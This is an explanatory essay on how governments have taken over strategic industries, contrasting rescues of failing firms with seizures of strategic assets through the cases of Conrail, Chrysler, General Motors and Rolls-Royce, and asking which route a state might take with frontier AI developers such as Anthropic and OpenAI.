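# Bailout or seizure: how states have taken over strategic industries, and which route AI developers may follow

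## Two routes by which states take over companies

In a state takeover, a government takes ownership of a private company, control over its main decisions, or both. Over roughly the past century, governments that otherwise favor private enterprise have taken over railroads, telephone networks, carmakers, an aircraft-engine maker and uranium mines. These takeovers have tended to begin in one of two ways. In some, a firm was about to collapse and the government would not let its services stop. In others, the government wanted control of something the firm could do, most often for war, regardless of the firm's finances.

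Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now raise the same question of whether a government that took control of a company would be rescuing it or commandeering it. American politics in 2026 has made the question less hypothetical. By April the federal government had become the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to give up one of its founding principles on the use of its AI. In June, President Trump came to agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that it might be time for partial government ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

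Officials who rescue a firm usually want to make it profitable again and then give up control of it. Those who seize a firm want its output, and they may want it for as long as the threat that prompted the seizure lasts.

### Ownership and control

Strictly, nationalization means the state takes ownership of a firm or an industry. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* uses the word more broadly, for any clear shift in ownership, control or both, because American governments have often run businesses without acquiring them. During and after the First World War, for example, the federal government operated the railroads for more than two years while private companies still owned the track and trains.

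A government can also own shares in a company without controlling it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a ring-fenced public fund hold any state stake in an AI company, and would cap or suspend the fund's voting rights. Citizens would share in the profits without a ministry dictating what the company's models may output.

Full ownership is one end of a wide range of state control. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) uses its title to describe growing state control over private AI firms through contracts, orders, reviews and partial stakes. The paper describes thirteen sets of "policy levers" and arranges the options within each set from light to heavy. Oversight ranges from data feeds on a company's operations, through inspections, to government liaisons who work permanently inside the lab. Control of computing power ranges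 from a duty to report large clusters of chips to state ownership of the clusters. Shareholding starts with a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 percent, followed by a golden share, which lets a government veto certain decisions whatever fraction of the firm it owns. The heaviest options are a majority holding, as in General Motors in 2009, and a complete buyout, for which the paper's example is the railroad Conrail in 1976.

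A commenter on the essay objected that the term covers too much. A government contract or a reporting duty does not amount to nationalization, and most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone thinking the state has taken them over. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label does not fit many of the individual levers. Kalash also uses too broad a definition, counting subsidies, procurement and export controls and concluding that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that definition, the nationalization of farming and aerospace began long ago.

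The line between regulation and takeover is better drawn by who makes the main decisions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum and identifies the real dispute as who holds the models, who can release them, who has access to them, and who has the final say over their use. A government that receives test results before a launch is regulating, but one that can hold back a particular company's launch at its own discretion, or claim priority use of that company's computers, has some of the powers an owner normally has. The line is still blurry because drug regulators also stop launches, though they apply a general standard to every applicant and do not seek the drug for their own use.

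### How rescue and seizure differ

In the failing-firm route, a state takes over a company that is about to collapse because it will not let the company's services stop. In the strategic-asset route, a state takes over a company because it wants control of a valuable capability, whether or not the company is in trouble.

| | Failing-firm route | Strategic-asset route |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The firm is running out of money | The state wants a capability, or wants to deny it to others |
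| Typical legal instrument | Loans, loan guarantees and share purchases, often alongside a bankruptcy | A wartime statute, a seizure order or a compulsory purchase |
| Price | Little for the shares, a great deal for debts and later losses | Compensation for property that still has a market value |
| Stated aim | Keep services and jobs going until the firm can stand alone | Secure output, supply or secrecy for defense |

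A loan guarantee, the mildest instrument in the table, is a state's promise to repay a firm's lenders if the firm cannot. It gives the state an interest in the firm's survival, and can lead to a takeover if the state later acquires shares or a say in management.

Porcaro explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) that American governments can take almost any private property, including land, patents and corporate stock. But the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires them to pay "just compensation", which for a healthy company starts near the market price. In Porcaro's hypothetical example, a firm has 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take all of them for about $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still appoint the board, though the remaining shareholders might sue. A bankrupt firm's shares are worth next to nothing,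 so in a rescue the expense comes afterwards, when the state must put in money to keep the company open.

### Sorting the cases

Governments often give several reasons for a takeover at once, and a firm can be both insolvent and militarily useful. To sort the cases, it helps to ask whether the state would have acted if the firm had been solvent, and whether it would have acted if the product had not mattered to security.

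A takeover follows the strategic-asset route if the government would have acted even if the company were solvent, but would not have acted without a security interest. During the First World War, the Mosler Safe Company of Hamilton, Ohio, was unwilling or unable to make war materials at a price the government thought reasonable. The government seized the company and hired another private firm to run it. Hanna mentions no threat of bankruptcy. A takeover is a rescue if the government stepped in to save a service or jobs, and would have done so without a security interest but not if the firm had been profitable.

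A case is mixed if the state would not have taken over the company without both its financial distress and a strategic need for its products. During the same war, the Federal Enameling and Stamping Company of McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, which made fuses, told the government that it was about to close for lack of money. The government took the company over and gave it to a federally owned operating corporation to run. Presumably it would not have taken over a solvent fuse maker that was delivering on time, or rescued a bankrupt company whose products were not needed for the war.

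In a few cases the answer to both questions is yes, and these cases fall outside both routes. In 1939 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, bought most of the generating plants of Tennessee's largest private electricity monopoly for about $78 million. The company had fought the agency in court and lost. The purchase was meant to provide cheap public power in a poor region, not to rescue the company or serve national defense.

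Both questions concern events that never happened, so the answers are judgments that people will dispute. The reasons a government announces are weak evidence, because officials choose them to suit courts and voters. How it treated comparable firms is better evidence, such as whether it also seized solvent competitors or let civilian companies of the same size fail.

An AI developer could easily become a mixed case. The Cairo Review notes that Anthropic had already built its Claude models into classified government systems before its quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026. If a supplier in that position ran out of cash, officials would face a bankruptcy and a security problem at the same time, and it would be hard to tell afterwards which had prompted the government to act.

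### What makes an asset strategic

The security question depends on a word, "strategic", that politicians apply freely. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to give it a definite meaning. They propose a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those making the decision, so that firms or individual branches of the military, left alone, will invest too little or take too much risk. Rivalry is the degree to which that benefit or harm falls on one nation and not on its competitors. (Ding and Dafoe label this third factor "nationalization", which in their usage has nothing to do with state ownership.)

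Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so there is no externality for a government to correct. A brewing technique that takes long practice to perfect might keep competitors out, but national power does not depend on brewing. Basic medical research is important and firms underinvest in it, but its results also spread to rival countries.

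Ding and Dafoe then distinguish three ways in which the externality can arise. The "cumulative" logic applies where an early lead makes further gains easier and latecomers face high barriers. Their example is aircraft engines. When the paper was written, Chinese defense firms still lagged in this field despite state support, because engines are expensive to develop and the learning curve is steep. The "infrastructure" logic applies where a technology improves many other activities and its makers cannot charge for all the gain, as with American railroads between 1850 and 1890. Militaries also neglect such technologies. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and did not share it with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters went up to meet it.

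The "dependency" logic concerns supplies that someone could cut off and that have few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile supplied almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British naval blockade then stopped the shipments. A state can also depend on a domestic supplier. In November 1988 the American company Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fiber used in missiles and rockets, announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. Qualifying another source would have taken longer than the existing stock would last. The trigger was mixed, as it was with the fuse maker, but this time government and aerospace officials were able to keep the company open by negotiating a deal.

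Ding and Dafoe find all three logics at work in AI. They think the infrastructure logic is the most central, since AI can change a wide range of industries, as electricity did. The cumulative logic appears where more users bring more data and better models, and the dependency logic appears in the supply of advanced chips.

Their theory is about which assets deserve attention from the top of government. It does not predict seizure, and they warn that identifying an asset as strategic does not by itself justify an industrial policy for it. Attention can mean research money or export controls. However, one of their footnotes says that nuclear weapons, though important, may score low on the externality factor because states have already taken on all the costs and benefits. State ownership is therefore one way to close the gap between what private decision-makers want and what the nation needs.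 Officials also misjudge that gap. In 1986 the US government designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere, although many countries made the standard models. A takeover by the strategic-asset route therefore depends on what officials believe is strategic at the time, even if they have poor grounds for believing it.

### What there is to seize in an AI developer

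A frontier AI developer consists mainly of its staff, model weights, computers and customers. The weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained AI model, are the easiest part to seize because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The staff are the hardest because a state that buys out their employer does not own them. Cheng and Katzke observe that a government-run allocation of AI talent would in the extreme case require conscription, and Porcaro expects that engineers might leave. Customers can also leave, even if they are under contract.

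jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* likens the labs to heavy industry because they control so much land, electrical capacity and computing hardware, though much of the hardware can belong to other companies. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company had spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of the year. It had also signed $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity with companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and it cannot cancel 70 percent of that sum. A government that took over Anthropic would acquire the right to use other companies' machines and the duty to pay for them. To get the machines themselves, it would have to deal with their owners, though Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips.

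Taking control of the company itself may cost less than its size suggests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class of stock, held by a trust, that elects a majority of the board, and a single founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Neither has any claim on profits. Porcaro suggests that a government could seize only these and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list, though a court might well object to such a new method. OpenAI is similarly exposed because a nonprofit with 26 percent of the stock appoints the entire board. Google DeepMind has no separate shareholders to buy out, so a government would have to separate it from Alphabet.

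### Five facts about each case

Comparing a wartime arms factory with a modern AI developer requires the same facts about both: what triggered the takeover, which legal instrument the state used, what it paid, who ran the operation, and how the arrangement ended. Hanna's account of a small case, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, covers all five. A labor dispute triggered the takeover. The company, which had a large government contract, was at odds with the National War Labor Board over taking back workers it had fired over contracts that forbade them to join a union. The War Department seized the company in September 1918 on an order from President Wilson. The army's Ordnance Department ran the factory through a federally owned corporation, which avoided the civil-service rules that would have applied under direct government operation. The government returned the business in early 1919. Smith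 & Wesson received 30 percent of the compensation it claimed and did not appeal.

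## American rescues: Conrail, Chrysler and General Motors

Penn Central, the largest railroad in the United States, ran out of cash in June 1970. Over the next seventeen years the federal government spent more than $7 billion to keep freight trains running in the Northeast and Midwest and then return them to private owners. The government's rescues of Chrysler in 1980 and General Motors in 2009 were quicker. Chrysler gave federal officials a say in its decisions but no shares. At General Motors, the government held most of the shares but promised to leave the managers alone.

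### Why Penn Central failed

The Pennsylvania and New York Central railroads were both making money when they merged to form Penn Central, according to Trains' *Penn Central history remembered*. Within about two years the merged company, by then the country's sixth-largest corporation, was bankrupt.

Some of its trouble was common to all American railroads. *Economic Viability of Conrail* (Dayton, 1986), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how trucks took the most valuable and urgent freight as the interstate highways spread. Regulators controlled what the railroads charged and made them keep running services that lost money. As profits fell, the railroads put off maintenance, service got worse, and more customers left. Railroads in the Northeast and Midwest suffered most, partly because manufacturers were moving their plants elsewhere. Eastern rail freight fell 16 percent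 between 1947 and 1974, while the national total grew slightly, according to the United States Railway Association's *Final System Plan* (1975), the government's plan for rebuilding these railroads.

Penn Central also caused some of its own problems. Hanna quotes the writer Philip Longman, who says that the company's feuding managers neglected the track, falsified the accounts and spent what they could raise on turning the railroad into a conglomerate. Time's *The Biggest Bankruptcy Ever*, published just after the collapse, adds that Penn Central was paying for long-term projects with short-term loans, which it had to keep renewing. The railroad lost $182 million in 1969. The group had already pledged most of its salable property against some $2.6 billion of debt. Of that debt, $700 million fell due in 1970, and by June the group could borrow no more. The railroad told the court that it could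 not pay bills totaling only about $32 million.

The Nixon administration had tried to prevent Penn Central's bankruptcy. A few weeks earlier it had agreed that the Defense Department would underwrite $200 million of bank loans to the railroad under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president prioritize defense orders and finance production needed for national defense. Time reports that Wright Patman, the Texas populist who chaired the House Banking Committee, attacked the plan as illegal. Other critics threatened to make an election issue of what they called a bailout for the administration's friends in business and banking. The administration withdrew its offer, and the railroad filed for bankruptcy on June 21.

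Although the administration turned to a defense law, this was not a strategic-asset case, because the bankruptcy court kept the trains running and the army could still ship by rail. The act probably appealed because it offered money without a new vote in Congress. Even so, $200 million would not have lasted long against $700 million of maturing debt. When the administration then asked Congress for a broader power to guarantee loans to transport companies, Senator Vance Hartke told a U.S. Senate hearing that "Bank Bail-out Bill" would be a better title. A year later the defense contractor Lockheed did get guarantees, for nearly $250 million.

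### Amtrak takes over the passenger trains

Passenger trains were the first part of the railroad business that the state took over. Travelers had switched to highways and airlines, and the number of passenger trains had fallen from some 20,000 in 1929 to about 500. After Penn Central collapsed, Congress set up Amtrak, a publicly owned corporation, to run passenger trains.

A railroad could hand over its passenger service to Amtrak by paying it in cash, equipment or other property, in return for Amtrak stock or a tax deduction. A railroad that refused had to keep running basic passenger trains until 1974. Hanna reports that 20 of the 26 eligible railroads accepted. They contributed about $197 million, including $52 million from Penn Central.

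Hanna calls this "essentially, a voluntary nationalization". The owners paid the state to take the business because, for nearly all of them, passenger trains were a drain on the rest of the company. Most observers expected Amtrak to be a brief experiment before passenger trains disappeared. It began operating on May 1, 1971, attracted more riders as it repaired its equipment, and is still publicly owned. A government needs a buyer to leave a rescued business, and it is unlikely to find one for a service that loses money on most of its routes.

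### Designing Conrail

A bankruptcy court can hold off creditors and reduce debts, which is enough to save a company whose underlying business makes money. But Penn Central's trains kept running at a loss under the court's protection, and Trains magazine puts the company's 1970 deficit at $325.8 million.

*Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (Eizenstat and White, 1980), a memo to President Carter, included a Justice Department history of the railroad's bankruptcy. By early 1973 it was clear that Penn Central needed a different network and a large federal investment. Bankruptcy law provided no quick way to redraw the network and no way to deliver the federal money. In May 1974 the court decided that Penn Central could not earn enough to reorganize.

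By then seven railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were bankrupt. Dayton reports that together they carried nearly half of all rail traffic in the regions they served. Congress responded with the Regional Rail Reorganization Act, which became law in January 1974. The act created a planning body, the United States Railway Association, and provided for a new freight company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail.

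The association had eleven directors. Three were the Treasury secretary, the transportation secretary and the chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. The president appointed the others with the Senate's consent. They included a union official, a former mayor, a vice president of General Mills whom shippers had recommended, and a former president of the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

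The planners reviewed the bankrupt railroads' network line by line and excluded 6,918 miles, which made up 31 percent of the mileage but carried only 2.2 percent of the freight. A state could keep an excluded line open by subsidizing it or buying it. Many witnesses at public hearings wanted all such lines to run for another two years while the planners refined their methods. The planners replied that further refinement would achieve little because the lines carried so little traffic.

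They also looked for private buyers. They studied transferring all the viable lines to solvent railroads and concluded that this was not feasible before Conrail existed. The Chessie System, a solvent competitor, tentatively agreed to pay $22 million in cash and $82 million in bonds for parts of Penn Central and two smaller bankrupt railroads, the Reading and the Erie Lackawanna. Talks with another solvent competitor, the Norfolk & Western, produced no agreement. The Chessie sale later fell through, and Conrail took those lines too.

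The state became the railroad's owner because bankruptcy could not stop the losses, no private company would take the whole system, and a shutdown would have cut off freight to much of the country's heavy industry. This was a clear case of the failing-firm route. The government did not try to take over Chessie or the Norfolk & Western, which were solvent and served much of the same territory. When the U.S. Congress (1986) later recorded its reasons, it cited a "transportation emergency" and did not mention defense.

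The planners thought they were avoiding nationalization, and described Conrail as a test of whether the industry could stay private. Legally it was a private, for-profit company. Its common shares went to a special court, which was to distribute them to the bankrupt railroads' estates as part of the payment for their property. The government received debentures (a form of loan) and preferred stock in return for its money. But Conrail depended on the Treasury to rebuild its track and cover its losses. Eizenstat and White told Carter in 1980 that it had been, "de facto, a nationalized company" since the act. The government had the power and costs of an owner several years before it acquired the common shares.

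### Losses, deregulation and recovery

Conrail began running trains on April 1, 1976, with more than 99,000 employees and 17,000 miles of routes. The planners had forecast a profit in 1979. According to GAO (1978), the audit office of Congress, they had assumed that Conrail would need only $2.026 billion of federal money. By October 1978 Conrail said it would need another $1.3 billion, as GAO's *Conrail Faces Continuing Problems* (1978) reports. Conrail lost $430 million in 1978 and about $1.55 billion in its first five years.

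Two laws then changed the rules for Conrail. The Staggers Rail Act of October 1980 gave all railroads much more freedom to set prices and abandon unprofitable lines. The Northeast Rail Service Act of 1981 relieved Conrail of its commuter trains, exempted it from state taxes and ended the lifetime job protection that the 1974 law had given its workers. Under the same act, if Conrail could not show by 1983 that it could be profitable, the government would start negotiating to transfer it to other railroads in pieces.

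Thompson (1985), writing for the Congressional Research Service, gives further reasons for the recovery. Stanley Crane, a respected railroad manager, took over as chairman in January 1981. For a time, employees accepted wages about 12 percent below the national rail average. Conrail reduced its workforce from about 100,000 to about 40,000, and the Treasury paid most of the cost of compensating the workers who lost their jobs or moved to lower-paid ones. Conrail made $39 million in 1981 and $500 million in 1984.

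So much changed at once that it is hard to say how much each measure contributed. But Conrail had largely finished rebuilding its track by 1980 and was still losing money, so investment alone was not enough. Regulation had helped to cause the bankruptcies, and only the government could remove it. Conrail's later profits were higher than an ordinary company's would have been, because it paid no state taxes.

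### What the public paid and what it got back

Dayton's figures for federal spending on the rescue, in the dollars of the time, are:

| Purpose | Years | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and grants before Conrail began | 1973–1976 | 496 |
| Purchases of Conrail's securities | 1976–1981 | 3,280 |
| Settlements with the bankrupt railroads' estates | 1981–1985 | 2,777 |
| Payments to protect workers | 1976–1985 | 552 |
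| Help for local rail services | 1976–1985 | 208 |
| Transfer of commuter services | 1982–1983 | 125 |
| **Total** | | **7,438** |

Federal spending totaled $10.3 billion in 1985 prices. A failed company can still be expensive to take over. More than a third of the money went to the old railroads' estates, because Penn Central's land, track and locomotives still had value and its creditors had a claim on them.

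The Supreme Court upheld the reorganization act in 1974 on the understanding that the estates would receive fair value for their property, with interest. The parties then argued for years over what fair value meant. Congress settled on "net liquidation value", which the planners had defined as the price the estates would get by selling the property for non-railroad uses. In a paper that reached the White House in December 1975, creditors objected to this measure because the government was taking the property to run trains on it.

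The government first valued Penn Central's share of the property at about $500 million, while Penn Central demanded about $12 billion. The case was costing the government about $20 million a year. By November 1980 the government's lawyers thought a court would more likely than not award over $1.5 billion. They also believed Penn Central would not accept less than about $1.36 billion, the amount it needed to redeem all the securities it had issued in its own reorganization.

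The two sides settled that month on a valuation of $1.46 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*. The law added interest at 8 percent a year from April 1976, which brought the payment to about $2.1 billion. By then the former railroad company had come out of bankruptcy and was buying manufacturers. Under the settlement, the company also had to give up its Conrail shares, which were worthless at the time. The government wanted them so that it could restructure Conrail again without compensating the old owners a second time.

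The government then had to sell its stake. The Department of Transportation contacted about 112 possible buyers and in 1985 chose Norfolk Southern, the holding company that controlled the Norfolk & Western. Officials doubted that Conrail could survive on its own, but Dayton's study projected that it could meet its obligations for ten years, even through a severe recession. The study valued the government's stake at between $1.1 billion and $5.6 billion.

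Many in Congress also feared that a merger would raise freight rates and eliminate thousands of jobs. In October 1986 Congress ordered a public share sale instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987) reports that the government sold its 85 percent stake in March 1987 at $28 a share, for $1.65 billion. The sale was then the largest initial share offering in American history, and it raised well over the $1.2 billion that Norfolk Southern had offered. Employees kept the other 15 percent, which they had received in exchange for concessions on pay and work rules.

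The government also took cash out of the company before the sale. The law required it to take $200 million and allowed it to take another $100 million. The Heritage Foundation's *The Conrail Sale* complained that this would make the shares less attractive. The transfer probably explains why Conrail puts the proceeds at $1.9 billion. Even at that figure, the government recovered only about a quarter of what it had spent, and less than it had paid to the estates alone. But these figures don't count the benefit of avoiding the damage that a shutdown would have done to the region's economy.

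Congress still restricted Conrail after the sale. For five years the company had to invest minimum sums in its railroad and keep its track in good repair, and it could not sell most of its rail business. For three years almost no investor could hold more than 10 percent of the votes. In 1997, after these limits had expired, two private railroads, CSX and Norfolk Southern, agreed to buy Conrail together, and they divided most of it between them. Congress had earlier refused to sell Conrail to Norfolk Southern.

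### Chrysler: control without ownership

By 1979 Chrysler, the country's tenth-largest manufacturer, was facing massive losses. It had fallen behind American and foreign competitors, while rising energy prices and new environmental rules added to its costs. The company had 134,000 employees, and its managers warned of large job losses if the government did not help.

The Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act became law in January 1980. Through a new body, the Loan Guarantee Board, the federal government guaranteed $1.2 billion in loans to the company. It took no shares at the outset, and Chrysler stayed out of bankruptcy.

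In exchange, Chrysler gave up some control. Hanna reports that the board could inspect all of Chrysler's books, documents and correspondence. Chrysler also needed the board's final approval to sell assets worth more than $5 million or sign labor contracts worth more than $10 million. Limits that low must have covered nearly every important sale or union agreement at a manufacturer of Chrysler's size. Hanna describes the arrangement as "verging on a nationalization". This fairly describes the board's power to block decisions, but Chrysler's managers still ran the company and decided what to propose.

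The government also received warrants, which gave it the right to buy 14.4 million Chrysler shares at $13 each. Had it used them, it would have owned about 12 percent of the company. By 1983 Chrysler had recovered and its shares were trading at around $30. The government auctioned the warrants, Chrysler bought them, and the public made a profit of $311 million. Some of the recovery came from quotas on Japanese cars, which were officially voluntary but which the US government had imposed. American car buyers presumably bore part of the cost of the rescue through higher prices, which the government's profit does not reflect.

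### General Motors: ownership with limits on control

President George W. Bush's administration began lending to General Motors (GM) in late 2008, as car sales collapsed in the financial crisis. President Obama continued the rescue but made further aid conditional on a government-led bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times' *Treasury sells rest of GM stock, ends bailout with $10.5-billion loss* (2013) puts the total investment at $49.5 billion and the government's largest stake in GM at 60.8 percent.

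The administration said it did not want to run a car company. The evening before GM filed for bankruptcy, officials said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the General Motors Restructuring* (2009) that the government would stay out of the company's daily operations and sell its shares as soon as practicable. CBS News reported that no government employees would sit on GM's board or work for the company.

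The policy had exceptions. An official explained in the Washington Examiner's *Obama: When it matters most, government will run GM* (2009) that the government would still vote on directors and on major corporate events or transactions. It also reserved the right to set conditions before it invested, a power it had already used freely. Horsley (2009) reported for NPR that the government had fired GM's chief executive, rejected the company's first restructuring plan as inadequate, and would handpick most of the new board.

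Officials had fired GM's chief executive and rejected the company's plan while the government was still only a lender. They could make these demands without owning shares because GM needed government money to survive. The Chrysler board's powers had also come from the company's need for government support. The government promised to restrain itself at GM just as it was about to gain the legal rights of a majority owner.

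Even the promise to leave daily operations to GM was less complete than it sounded. Obama said the company would make decisions such as where to build a new plant. Yet the restructuring plan his administration announced at the same time had GM pursue a commitment to build a new small car in an idle American factory whose workers belonged to the United Auto Workers union. Officials could more easily stay out of later management decisions because they had already settled some of the most sensitive ones.

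The rescued GM returned to the stock market in 2010, and the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, estimating its loss at about $10.5 billion. The following year a special inspector general raised the figure to $11.2 billion, partly because the Treasury had written off an $826 million claim on the old, bankrupt GM, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers’ bill for GM bailout* (2014). The government therefore recovered more than three-quarters of its money, a far better result than with Conrail. The policy of selling quickly may have added to the loss, because it discouraged officials from waiting for a higher share price. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew defended the program, saying it had helped avert the collapse of the American car industry. The program also included a second rescue of Chrysler, almost thirty years after the first. This time the government took shares in the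 company, and it lost about $1.3 billion of the $12.5 billion it put in.

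## Rolls-Royce: nationalization after the 1971 collapse

When Rolls-Royce failed in February 1971, Britain stood to lose the company that built and serviced the engines of much of its air force. The rescues of Conrail, Chrysler and General Motors, by contrast, had little to do with defense. Rolls-Royce had run out of money while developing an engine for an American airliner. Edward Heath's Conservative government had taken office the previous June opposed to spending public money on "lame ducks", meaning weak firms, but on the day of the collapse it announced that it would buy most of the business.

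### A price the company could not meet

In the late 1960s the world had only three important makers of large aircraft engines: Rolls-Royce and the American firms Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. Rolls-Royce's engines were aging. *Sustained Innovation* (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2004) cites a forecast that sales of its existing models would fall from £58.9 million in 1969 to £3.5 million in 1975. Boeing chose a Pratt & Whitney engine for its 747, and Rolls-Royce became convinced it had to enter the market for large engines. Its best chance was the TriStar, a three-engined airliner that Lockheed was designing. According to Time's *Rolls-Royce*, the Labour government was desperate for export earnings and pushed the company to do everything it could to win the order.

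Rolls-Royce won the order in March 1968 after undercutting General Electric. It agreed to supply 540 of its new RB211 engines for £350,000 each, then worth about $840,000. The contract fixed delivery dates and performance, with penalties for delay. Lockheed executives called it "the best price deal we ever made". The price could rise a little with inflation, but not enough to cover the inflation that followed or any trouble with the design.

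The RB211's design soon caused problems. The engine had three shafts, while rival engines had two, and Rolls-Royce had earlier dropped a test program for a three-shaft engine because it was short of money. The carbon-fiber fan blades failed a test that simulated hitting a bird, so engineers went back to titanium, which added 300 pounds to the engine and forced an expensive redesign. Lockheed also needed more thrust as its specifications for the aircraft changed. The final engine was to be twice as powerful as any Rolls-Royce had built.

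Four days after the collapse, Anthony Barber, the chancellor of the exchequer, set out the engine's costs in the House of Commons, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record. The company had first expected to spend £65 million on developing the engine and preparing to produce it. It raised the estimate to £75 million, then to £135 million in the autumn of 1970, and to at least £170 million by early 1971. Even that was too low, since a minister's figures in Hansard (1972) show about £100 million spent before the collapse and another £125 million expected after it.

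The cost of building each engine had also risen, to about £460,000. At the contract price, Rolls-Royce would lose £110,000 on every engine, or about £60 million on the whole order. The directors already knew in November 1970 that each engine would sell at a loss, but they carried on because the contract would have penalized them for stopping.

### Government aid and the receivership

The Labour government had agreed to contribute £47 million to the launch, about 70 percent of the first cost estimate, although such aid did not normally exceed half. A state agency, the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, then examined the company and lent it £10 million. The agency's former chairman later told a parliamentary committee that it had not believed Rolls-Royce's forecasts. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Rolls-Royce disclosure*, the agency had compiled a 50-page critical report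 a year before the collapse, but the government never received it.

In November 1970 the Conservative government promised up to £42 million more, conditional on a check by independent accountants, and banks promised another £18 million. The company failed before the accountants had finished, so the government never paid. But its promise had already encouraged others to lend. Rolls-Royce directors wrote to suppliers that the company's financial problems were over. The Labour politician Tam Dalyell, quoting the journalist Hugh Stephenson, told the Commons that many suppliers felt misled (Hansard, 1972).

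On January 22, 1971, the new chairman, Lord Cole, told the government that the company would have to stop work on the engine or deliver it six to twelve months late. Even a six-month delay would bring claims of £50 million. The board concluded that the company's losses would probably exceed its assets. Under British company law, the directors could not keep trading once they knew that the firm was insolvent. On February 4 they asked for a receiver, an outsider who runs or sells an insolvent firm for the benefit of its creditors.

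According to *The ghost of Rolls* (Wragg, 1973), the official inspectors' report, *Rolls-Royce Limited* (MacCrindle and Godfrey, 1973), blamed the failure on the former chairman, Sir Denning Pearson, and on Sir David Huddie, who had led the campaign for the Lockheed order. Wragg thought the politicians had received too little blame. He rejected the inspectors' charge that the directors had staked the company on a single project, since without the RB211 their only advanced project would have been the engine for Concorde. That is a fair defense of the decision to build a large engine, but it does not excuse the price, and Wragg himself called the company's technical and financial forecasting "abysmal".

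### Why the Conservatives bought it

Barber told the Commons that the government could have kept the old company in business by paying either to finish the Lockheed contract or to abandon it. In both cases it would have had to cover Lockheed's claims, and nobody could say how large those would be. The government refused both options. It also refused to accept any risk that Rolls-Royce's defense work would stop, because many of the Royal Air Force's planes could not fly without the company's engines.

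A week after the collapse, Frederick Corfield, the minister of aviation supply, told Parliament that the Harrier, Phantom and Jaguar military aircraft depended on Rolls-Royce for production, repairs and servicing (Hansard, 1971). He added that the Royal Navy relied on the company for a substantial part of its needs, and British European Airways for the engines of its whole fleet. Heath had said that Rolls-Royce supplied 81 air forces and 200 airlines. If their engines went without spare parts, foreign governments might turn to other suppliers.

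Some Conservatives would have preferred the receiver to find a private buyer. Corfield replied that nobody could be sure a bidder would come forward at once for all the assets that defense required. Meanwhile, the receiver would have a duty to save money, which could mean stopping work and dispersing equipment. The government could not buy the military business alone, because the civil and military sides shared an organization and facilities.

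Wragg called the purchase an overreaction and thought some delay and a bridging loan might have been enough. But a loan would have left Rolls-Royce bound to sell 540 engines at a loss and to pay for late delivery. A loan could have worked only if Lockheed had agreed to change the contract, and Lockheed had much less reason to agree while Rolls-Royce was solvent and still bound by it.

### Buying the assets and leaving the debts

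The *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971* became law on February 17, thirteen days after the collapse. The act let ministers use public money, with the Treasury's approval, to buy "any part of the undertaking and assets" of the company. It did not list the assets because the government had not had time to choose them. It also gave ministers no power of compulsory purchase, so they had to agree a price with the receiver.

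The government set up a new company, Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited, and held all its shares. In May the new company took over most of the aircraft-engine business and the marine and industrial engines based on the same technology. The receiver kept the car and diesel-engine businesses to sell privately. Corfield did not think the diesel division served the national interest as he judged it, even though Rolls-Royce employed half the working population of Shrewsbury, where the division had its factory.

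The old company also kept its debts and the Lockheed contract, which the receiver then dropped. If the government had bought the shares instead, it would have taken on all the company's obligations. Jeremy Thorpe, the Liberal leader, supported nationalization but said buying only the assets came close to using a legal device to avoid paying debts. He wanted the state to take 51 percent of the whole company and keep it together. The government answered that it had never been a party to the Lockheed contract. That was legally correct, but Labour and Conservative ministers had publicly backed the engine, and suppliers had extended credit partly for that reason.

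The government still wanted the RB211 if it could get better terms. It paid the receiver to continue work on the engine while it negotiated, and had committed about £24 million to this by May. Lord Carrington, the defense secretary, commissioned a study from veteran engineers, who concluded that they could solve the technical problems with a six-month delay and another £120 million.

Corfield announced the new terms on May 10. Lockheed would pay about £50 million more for the first 555 engines and waive the old contract's penalties for delay. The British government would provide about £130 million for development and production. The price of a set of three engines rose from $2.45 million to just under $3 million, according to answers Corfield sent to the US Congress (Hansard, 1971). The new contract also provided for late delivery but limited the damages.

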